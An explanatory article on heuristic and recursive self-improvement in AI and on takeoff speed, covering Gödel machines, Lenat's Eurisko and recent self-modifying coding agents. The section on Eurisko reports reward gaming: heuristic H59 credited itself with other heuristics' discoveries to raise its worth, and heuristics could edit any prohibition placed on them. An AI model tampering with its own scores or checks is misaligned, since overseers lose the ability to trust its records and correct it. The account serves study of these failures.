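# Heuristic self-improvement in AI and the speed of takeoff

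## What heuristic self-improvement means and how takeoff speed is defined

In heuristic self-improvement, an AI system changes how it decides or works, tests the changed version, and keeps it if it does better. A good test result is the only evidence that the change is an improvement; there is no proof. Programs have done this on a small scale since around 1980. Interest in it comes mostly from the possibility that a system that has improved itself might also be better at finding the next improvement. Gains would then compound, and the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable, which researchers call takeoff, could be short. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965, and by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing accounts of how much their current models help build the next ones.

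A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps with a choice or a search but isn't guaranteed to. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat created Eurisko, an early program that wrote heuristics of its own. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) defined a heuristic as any piece of knowledge that can guide a choice toward a promising action or away from an unpromising one. It has an if-part, which describes a situation, and a then-part, which gives the action. In one of his examples, the if-part is that a function takes two inputs of the same kind, and the then-part is to see what happens when both inputs are the same thing. Multiplication then gives squaring, and addition gives doubling. Subtraction always gives zero, which is hardly useful as a new operation.

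Lenat described heuristics as compiled hindsight. They work as long as new situations resemble old ones. They fail where nobody can collect data on the results, or where conditions change abruptly or so fast that a rule is outdated before it becomes useful. In 1982 he considered the lack of data the most restrictive of these limits, and he named mathematics, programming and games as the fields where a machine could gather its own results. Consistent with that list, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that training on self-generated material works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

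### Three levels of change

Imagine a program that has an hour to solve as many logic puzzles as it can. Its rule is to pick the puzzle it estimates will be quickest to solve. It records how long each type of puzzle takes, so its estimates improve. This is learning under a fixed procedure, because the rule for picking puzzles stays the same.

The program can also alter the rule itself. Suppose it adds a condition: take the puzzle that looks quickest, but skip any type it has failed three times in a row. It then tries both rules on the same 100 fresh puzzles, with an hour for each rule. The old rule solves 40 and the new one solves 46, so the program keeps the new one. It has changed its procedure heuristically, because its only evidence for the change is a six-puzzle difference that could be luck.

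Some part of the program had to propose that extra condition, perhaps by adding conditions at random. If the program can rewrite this part too, so that it first finds where the hour was wasted and then writes a condition to prevent that, the program is changing the procedure that makes the changes. Testing such a change takes more care, because a single run through the puzzles scores the picking rule, not the proposer that wrote it. A fair comparison starts the old and new proposers from the same picking rule, gives each the same number of attempts, and scores the rules they end up with.

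Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, and they call the part that proposes changes the improver. They also distinguish changes to the criterion of success, which the puzzle example doesn't include. A program that can edit its own scoring can give itself 100 out of 100 without solving anything.

Self-improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this sense to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. A better picking rule does not qualify by itself, because it helps the program solve more puzzles but not write better picking rules. Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily accelerate, since the difficulty of finding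 the next improvement may increase more than the system's ability to find it.

Sometimes one change improves both an AI system's product and its ability to make further improvements. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code) that edits its own code. They argue that self-modification is itself a coding task, so a better coder is also a better self-modifier. That is plausible, but they state it as an assumption, and researchers seldom check it directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on the same budget, so most claims of recursion rest on evidence of a better product.

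### Proof and test

The word "heuristic" marks a contrast with a stricter ideal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will pay. The design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out has two parts running side by side, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what the designers know of the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

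u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof about it. It stops when it has proved a statement of this form:

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

Then the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality is the value of leaving the code as it is. The search would then continue, so this value already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good locally but blocks a better one. The same proof covers the effect of the rewrite on all later rewrites. A change to the improver has to meet the same standard as a change to anything else, so the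 levels of the puzzle program become one. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

Schmidhuber acknowledges two limits on the machine. First, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove for this reason. Second, it must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove in the time and memory available. He replies that humans face the same limits. That is a fair answer to the first limit, but the second rules the method out in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from an extra tool, such as a test runner. Whether the tool helps depends on the tasks and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool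 tuned for one setup can confuse the agent in another. Proving that it helps would require axioms from which one could derive how billions of numerical weights will behave on future tasks, and nobody has such axioms.

Self-improvement also raises the logical problem of how a reasoner can trust whatever its successor proves without redoing the work. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave their model agents an axiom that allowed this trust for successors using the same proof system. The axiom was too strong, and an agent could use it to justify terrible decisions. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that if a formal system can prove "if this is provable in the system, it is true" for every statement, it can prove every statement, including false ones.

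So practical systems rely on testing, which has several drawbacks, including uncertainty about the results. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. Even that looks low, because when two equal programs play 10,000 decisive games, the number of wins for each typically varies by about 50 either way by chance. Turchin's example of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only 50 wins above an even split, and an equal program would win at least 5,050 games about one time in six.

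Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to recover part of the guarantee by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate and dividing a fixed risk of error across the whole series of changes. A designer might allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each one after that. If the tests are valid, the total risk never exceeds 5%, however long the series runs. But later changes need ever stronger evidence, so the system must either test more or reject more good changes.

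Tests also measure only what a new version can do now on the chosen tasks, and a good score reveals little about which later improvements that version makes possible or rules out. A system that always keeps the top scorer can reach a point where every small change makes things worse, although a much better design exists elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues respond by keeping an archive of every version that still works, including mediocre ones, in case one of them leads to a better design later. This helps, but it is itself a heuristic. The advantage of testing is that it applies to systems nobody can describe with axioms. *Gödel Machines* already counts Lenat's program among the methods that share the drawbacks of measuring usefulness instead of proving it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible implementation of the proof-based design appeared before language-model agents,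 whose designers relaxed the demand for proof.

### What changes, and who decides

The easiest parts of a modern AI system to change are the prompts, tools and stored notes around the model, and the code that runs them. This surrounding code is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It is ordinary text, so an agent can edit it in minutes and test the result the same day. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its scaffold while its model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen.

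Changing a model's weights is a deeper form of self-improvement. The model can generate practice problems or grade its own answers, and a training run then uses the results to update the weights. Changing the training method, meaning the algorithm, data recipe and reward scheme, is deeper still. In the deepest form, an AI system helps design a successor from scratch, which may share none of its weights. Each deeper form takes more computing power per attempt and longer to test, but it can also improve the system more, whereas a better prompt cannot add abilities the model has no capacity for.

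The phrase "without a programmer's input" covers at least four separate jobs: setting the goal, proposing a change, judging it and approving it. People can leave some of these to a machine and keep the others.

| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Proposes changes | Judges them | Approves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a coding assistant | Programmer | Programmer or AI | Programmer, using tests | Programmer |
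| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, by choosing the benchmark | The agent | Benchmark score | A fixed rule: any version that runs and can still edit code stays |
| Research agents inside a company | Staff | Mostly AI, on some tasks | Tests and staff | Staff |
| Fully closed loop | People at the outset, or the system | The system | The system | The system |

Chen, Wang and Qu say a human is in the loop when a person reviews each change, and on the loop when an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide on release. They put nearly all of the work they surveyed in the second group. Companies use terms more loosely. Some define recursive self-improvement as any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others mean AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report.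 It has been under way for years by the first definition, but had not happened by the second as of September 2026, when Anthropic described its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, anyone who claims that recursive self-improvement is happening should specify how much human involvement remains and where.

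### Whose self?

In November 2026, the writer Eryk Salvaggio raised a more basic problem in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. One example is Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. When Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to train a new model, Claude's own weights stay the same, and the result is a different model. Nothing has improved itself if the self is the set of weights. If the self is instead the company, with its staff, chips and models, it has improved itself, but in the same sense as any firm with a working research department.

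Salvaggio himself worries about the signal that tells a loop what counts as better. He cites Chen, Wang and Qu's description of every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment", and argues that a loop is only as good as its signal for the task at hand. Code has good signals because it passes or fails its tests, but there is no similarly good signal for choosing what to investigate. He argues that without fresh input, many copies of one model converge on the same ideas. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which agents working on research questions from unpublished papers managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

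This is evidence against a fully closed loop, at least with the models in that experiment. It is weaker evidence against the mixed arrangement that companies use, where people supply direction and variety while AI does a growing share of the rest. That arrangement could get faster even if no one can say what the "self" in its self-improvement is, but measuring its speed requires keeping the same boundary around the system throughout. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a usable test, in which a successor shows recursive gain if it can make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. If the boundary is drawn around a company, the work includes staff hours and computing power, so a company that builds its next model in half the time with four times the chips does not clearly pass.

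Whether progress counts as recursive can depend on what counts as the self. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement gives human history as its example of progress that is not recursive, because people passed on knowledge while their brains stayed the same. That holds if the self is a brain, but if it is a civilisation, the same history counts as recursive, because writing, universities and computers all made the next discovery easier.

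### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff speed, in the plainest sense, is the length of the interval between AI roughly as capable as people and AI far more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Kokotajlo summarises them for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between the categories.)

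Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, preferred a test that economists could apply. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to history, looking for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times that number. He found two, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are thin.

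Bostrom measures takeoff speed by AI capability and Christiano measures it by economic output, so they can classify the same takeoff in opposite ways. Suppose that AI systems still short of human ability spread through industry and double world output in four years. One laboratory's system then reaches human level and is far beyond it four days later. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's durations but slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first.

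A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's durations and fast by Christiano's test. AI might match people and then need 25 years to pull far ahead, while high costs or strict laws keep it out of most work. If those barriers then fell all at once, output could double within a year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a milder version, in which AI advances gradually but hardly shows in economic figures until it is close to transforming everything.

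A reader's reply under the same title, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives a numerical example. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, people produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples annually. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output reaches 100, as the total goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was near 101, so output has already almost doubled, and ordinary growth in what people produce completes the doubling. That makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 12.5 units, with no four-year doubling before it, and the takeoff is fast. Under these assumptions, the classification depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. In both cases, AI goes from a tiny share of the economy to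 most of it within a few years.

Many writers also use "slow" to mean smooth, with no sudden jump. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one.

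## Eurisko, the program that rewrote its own heuristics

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, an earlier program of Lenat's that ran short of things to discover. Lenat finished AM in 1976 as his doctoral project at Stanford University. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and 243 heuristics for inventing further concepts, finding examples of them and judging which were interesting. AM altered its concepts, tried out the results and put more effort into the ones that scored well, without being given a theorem to prove.

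*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how AM got from sets to numbers. AM tested whether two sets were equal by taking an element of the first, checking that the second also contained it, removing it from both, and repeating until nothing was left. Two sets picked at random are almost never equal, and AM had a heuristic for creating looser versions of tests that hardly ever succeed. One looser version skips the check and removes one element from each set at a time. It succeeds if both sets run out together, so it tests whether they have the same number of elements. From there AM went on to arithmetic, and it reached the primes by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors.

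In its longest run, which took an hour of computing time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat considered about half of them reasonable. It then began defining worse concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to Johnson (1984), *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on Lenat's papers and an interview with him.

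Lenat concluded that AM could invent concepts but not the heuristics needed to explore them. For example, AM had defined twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) from primes, primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the union of sets. Only union had heuristics of its own, so AM was doing number theory with rules of thumb about sets. It found both the unique factorisation theorem (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in just one way) and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but it could not estimate that the first would matter more. When Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, AM had the same problem. Adding geometry heuristics by hand delayed the collapse, which supports his diagnosis but also suggests that any fixed set of heuristics eventually stops being enough.

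### Heuristics stored as objects

A heuristic in AM was a block of code that the program could run but not examine. In Eurisko, a heuristic is a record made up of named slots, in the same format as the record for a number, a weapon or a circuit. The rule that loosened set equality looks roughly like this, with the slot names in plain English:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Relevant if | A test succeeds less than 5% as often as the average test |
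| Resources needed | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Task to add | Find more general versions of the test |
| Worth to change | The test down 10%, its special cases down 50%, its generalisations up 20% |
| Good example | Loosening "equal sets" to "same length" |
| Bad example | Loosening "equal sets" to "same first element" |
| Average running time | 9.4 seconds |
| Worth of this heuristic | 600 |

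*EURISKO*, Lenat's main account of the program, also published in 1983, describes three nested loops. The outermost picks a topic, such as games or number theory, and stays with it for minutes or occasionally days. Each topic has an agenda, a ranked list of tasks with the reasons for doing them. The middle loop rechecks the reasons for the top task, since they may be out of date, and moves the task down if another now outranks it. If the task stays on top, Eurisko collects the heuristics attached to the relevant concept and to more general concepts, and the innermost loop runs them. Afterwards the program records how long everything took, which heuristics succeeded and what they created. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might remove the obstacle.

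These results raise or lower worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two such numbers. The first measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it dropped from 500 to 100 as simulated ships that carried them kept losing. The second measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko's search, and it dropped from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons and got little from them. Other things being equal, heuristics with higher worth run first.

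Eurisko stored concepts and heuristics as records in the same format, so a heuristic that improved concepts could also work on heuristics, including itself. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of higher-level rules.

### What happened to one heuristic

A heuristic labelled H12 had a good record. Another heuristic was a rule to generalise anything that had often succeeded, so Eurisko added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda. When Eurisko reached that task, a third heuristic was applied to the slot containing H12's quick relevance check. The conditions in that slot were joined by "and", so all of them had to be true, and the third heuristic replaced "and" with "or".

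The altered copy passed the quick check much more often, but it passed the full check no more often than before and saved no noticeable time. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising the quick-check slot, and a third prohibited changing the main connective of any slot. Most of these were far too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and tracked the results. The first became a permanent rule, as did a variant of the second.

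Sometimes a rewrite worked. Lenat reports that a heuristic called R26, which tended to set off large amounts of slow work, was applied to itself and produced a version that ran only when there was plenty of processor time. The new version's worth rose as the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

Lenat gives one numerical comparison of how much such changes improved the program's ability to find further ones. The heuristic H13 recommended creating specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful, and Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat then restarted the program from scratch, adding the four heuristics that Eurisko had written and rated highest in the first run.

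| Versions of H13 produced | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Same as the original in effect | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower, but with the same actions | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would hardly ever run | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The number of tasks fell from 500 to 75 and processor time from 34 minutes to 9. This comes close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for, because both runs began from the same state except for the improvements. The gain came entirely from avoiding wasted work, since the second run found no more useful versions than the first. Lenat also tested the four heuristics on the same exercise that had produced them, so part of the gain may come from their having recorded which paths failed on that exercise. He still had to write rules by hand to screen out the remaining harmful versions.

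### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to about 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship involved about 50 design choices. The battles needed few tactical decisions, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, on subjects such as weapons, damage and the game's rules, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and compared the winner with the loser. It proposed several general rules that would have favoured the winning design and tested them on earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between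 them. The alterations were random at first, but the surviving rules increasingly restricted them. According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament.

The final fleet hardly resembled the starting one. It had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The other entrants mostly brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be optimal. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. Most opponents resigned early, and the fleet won the national tournament in July 1981.

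The fleet included an unusual ship that was tiny, unarmed and so agile that normal weapons could not hit it. Eurisko came across the idea when a losing fleet's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy could not destroy. In the final, Lenat pointed out that he could leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, then restart the battle, as often as he liked. His opponent surrendered without fighting.

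Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledges that there is little to learn about real navies from such loopholes. He argues that Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because human players applied what works in real life while Eurisko searched the rules as written.

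The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. Some of its general heuristics still applied, especially one that favoured values close to, but not at, the extreme. According to Johnson, the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, and Lenat said he could not have produced a winning fleet that quickly in the first year. This is the best evidence that what Eurisko had learned made its next search faster, but it isn't conclusive, because Lenat had also learned a good deal about the game by then and reports no run on the 1982 rules without the earlier heuristics. The organisers told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped.

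### How much of it was Lenat

Eurisko ran overnight, and every morning Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%, and says that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised some that it undervalued and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of its time.

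The 60/40 split is an impression, not a measurement, but we can estimate how often Lenat intervened. The 1981 fleet took about 500 hours of computing, and he stepped in roughly every 12 hours, so there were about 40 rounds of human selection. The simulator scored the fleets without his help, but the heuristics were selected using both their track record and his judgment, so the tournament results don't show how well Eurisko could have selected heuristics alone.

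Eurisko's other notable success was the design of three-dimensional computer chips, for which Lenat had expert help. The program combined regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out what the resulting device did and checked whether that was useful. It soon reproduced known components such as the silicon diode. James Gibbons, a chip expert at Stanford, then decided that the program was working at too detailed a level, and the team redescribed the problem in terms of conducting paths. A heuristic about symmetry soon led to a small device that computes two logical functions at once, and Lenat's team made it the basic unit of their designs.

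About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search used roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. One very compact memory cell came from a bug. Eurisko had removed some conditions from a test, so cells on the right edge of the grid counted as neighbours of cells on the left edge. The design works only on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

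Eurisko had less success in other fields. In 500 hours of work on mathematics, it produced 200 concepts that Lenat confirmed as interesting, 11 of them heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat names only Traveller and chip design as fields where Eurisko found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. Both fields were largely unexplored, had far too many possibilities to search exhaustively, and allowed a computer to run the experiments. Lenat concedes that explaining the successes by these features is circular, because he derived the features from the same successes.

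### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't tell what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59 gained from all the good results without contributing to any of them.

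Eurisko varied its heuristics and promoted those with the best records, and H59 could edit the records. Doing so raised its worth more reliably than making discoveries, so the behavior did not require anything like an intention to cheat. Forbidding it was difficult because heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any prohibition. Lenat finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

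The protected code was an exception to the idea that the program could revise every part of itself, and probably an unavoidable one, as similar trouble in recent coding agents suggests. It can keep a heuristic from falsifying its record, but it can't ensure that the record measures the right thing. The ships with 101 crew members had accurate worth ratings, but they got them in a simulator whose rules had a loophole. That suited Lenat, who wanted to win the game, but it would have been a failure if he had wanted advice on naval design.

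In another case, an experiment produced a heuristic for eliminating all heuristics written by the machine. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

### Why the gains did not compound

Lenat's explanation begins with AM, whose success he came to see as something of a fluke. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp, a language closely tied to mathematics, and made new concepts by editing those programs. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small edit to one often produced another. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, edits seldom produced anything useful. AM's problem was therefore only partly a lack of suitable heuristics.

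When Lenat first let AM's heuristics rewrite one another in 1976, the results were terrible every time, because some heuristics had more than a page of code in a single condition or action. Over the next six years, he and his colleagues divided that code among more and more specialised slots. Edits often produced valid heuristics only after the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown centred their 1984 paper *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* on this fit between representation and subject.

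If they are right, a self-improving program of this type depends on a notation in which small changes tend to make sense, and its own discoveries gradually reduce that advantage. To keep improving, it has to revise the notation. Eurisko could do some of this. When its chip designs accumulated long lists of parts, it split the slot for parts into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Lenat considered this one of the program's most important abilities in the long run, but it happened rarely, and people had built most of the notation that made the program work.

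A second obstacle was the effort needed to test heuristics. Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. Testing a heuristic for finding heuristics would presumably take even more. With a fixed amount of computing, Eurisko could therefore run the fewest tests on the changes that could have made it better at improving itself.

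Eurisko got better at avoiding bad heuristics and at designing fleets, but the process that generated changes stayed largely as Lenat had written it. Although Lenat had stored the control loops as ordinary records so that Eurisko could rewrite them, he reports that every attempt produced bugs. Eurisko's edits to its other code were mostly useless or harmful, with an occasional improvement, such as replacing an equality test with a faster one.

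Lenat's list of possible cures for AM consisted of new editing operations, new heuristics, new slots and closer cooperation with a human expert. Eurisko was his attempt at new heuristics, but by 1983 he considered new slots and cooperation with an expert the most powerful and plausible. He continued in that direction in 1984 with Cyc, a long-running project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, on the theory that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much on its own. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson later disagreed about what this history implies for recursive self-improvement in general.

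### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about Eurisko comes from Lenat. He did not publish the code, and no other group reproduced the fleets or the chip designs. His papers also disagree on details. The 1982 account gives the winning fleet 93 ships instead of 96, and it describes an incident much like that of H12, but with a different heuristic, a different edit and worse consequences. These differences may be slips, or the papers may describe separate incidents. The main claims aren't affected, but readers had no program to check the details against. The tournament victories are better documented, since they took place in public and a Traveller magazine printed the 1981 fleet. They confirm that the fleet was good, but not how Lenat and Eurisko arrived at it.

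After Lenat's death in 2023, programmers found source code for AM and Eurisko in a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and have since got a version of Eurisko running. People can now use the working code to check whether the slots, agendas and worth values operate as he described. Running the code cannot reproduce the 1981 result by itself, because the winning fleet also depended on what Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning. A more useful experiment would be to run Eurisko on a similar game with nobody filtering its heuristics, then restart it from the same starting fleet with the heuristics it had learned.

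## How present systems rewrite and test their own procedures

Eurisko could make sensible edits to its heuristics only after Lenat and his colleagues had spent years dividing them into pieces about three lines long. Language models make that preparation unnecessary, because they can read and edit ordinary code. Since 2023, researchers have built a series of systems around this ability, and most of them run some version of the same loop:

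1. Choose a version of the agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have a language model read that version's code and a record of its failures, and propose a change.
3. Run the changed version on a set of test tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it meets some standard, and otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out, then pick the version with the best results.

Whether the loop is self-improvement depends on which agent writes the changes in step 2. If one unchanged agent writes every change, the loop is a plain search for better programs. If the chosen version rewrites its own code, a better version may also write better changes. Researchers can run the loop both ways, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference.

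### What the systems change

An early example is the system that Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built around GPT-4. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a scoring function, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on its own code. Its score is the average result of the programs it produces on a set of practice tasks:

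score(I) = average over tasks of u( I(u, s) )

In STOP, an improver I takes a scoring function u and a starting solution s to a task, and returns a revised solution, I(u, s). In each round, the current improver produces its own replacement, and STOP keeps no archive of improvers.

The practice task was to find the hidden rule used to label strings of ten bits. Each label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong. Average results on new examples rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then ran one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five other problems. It beat the original improver on all five, with gains ranging from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 on a logic problem. This is fairly direct evidence of a better improver, because the score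 measures what the improver produces.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the loop to a whole coding agent. Its first agent has only two tools, a command line and an editor that can change a file only by rewriting all of it. In each iteration, a separate model reads the log of a task that the chosen agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code. The new version attempts 10 test tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, the most promising versions attempted another 140.

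Zhang and colleagues choose parents at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few offspring:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. Useful changes included an editor that could replace a few lines and a routine that tried a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

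The DGM still uses an agent's own score to judge its promise as a parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.28 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore scores an agent by the combined results of that agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 30 of 80, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its descendants 51 of 80. The DGM's formula would give A the higher score term, but HGM usually chooses B, because the combined results are 42 successes in 100 for A and 60 in 100 for B. HGM also tests agents one task at a time, and can stop testing a bad one early. On two benchmarks, the combined measure had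 correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the measure's advantage on the first benchmark shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

Two 2026 successors to the DGM changed other parts of the loop. The DGM's procedure for turning a failure into an instruction is fixed and specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program, and the system can edit all of it. Some of its versions added a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

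*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MGM, a system built on HGM that gives the model more evidence for each change. A single failed task has many possible causes. MGM can show the model two tasks that the same agent failed, which points to a common weakness. It can also show how agents from two different branches handled the same task, which points to what they did differently. These records come from tests the system has already run, so the comparisons need no extra testing.

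Most of these experiments use two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has 225 exercises in several programming languages, most of which involve writing a single file. To save money, researchers usually run the loop on about 60 tasks from either benchmark.

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Benchmark | Start and end scores | Size of the run |
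|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | GPT-4, scoring function | Logic problem not used for practice | 21.2% to 75.1% | 4 rounds |
| DGM | The agent's code, prompts and tools | Models, diagnosis of failures, choice of parents, tests | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% to 50.0% | 80 new versions, about $22,000 and two weeks |
| HGM | The agent's code, prompts and tools | Models, choice of parents, tests | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% to 56.7% | 800 task attempts, 517 CPU-hours |
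| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for changing it | Models, choice of parents, tests | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% to 26.7% | 80 new versions |
| MGM | The agent's code, prompts and tools | Model, choice of parents, tests | Polyglot, about 60 tasks | 50.8% to 93.2% | 24 new versions, 40 hours on 8 GPUs |

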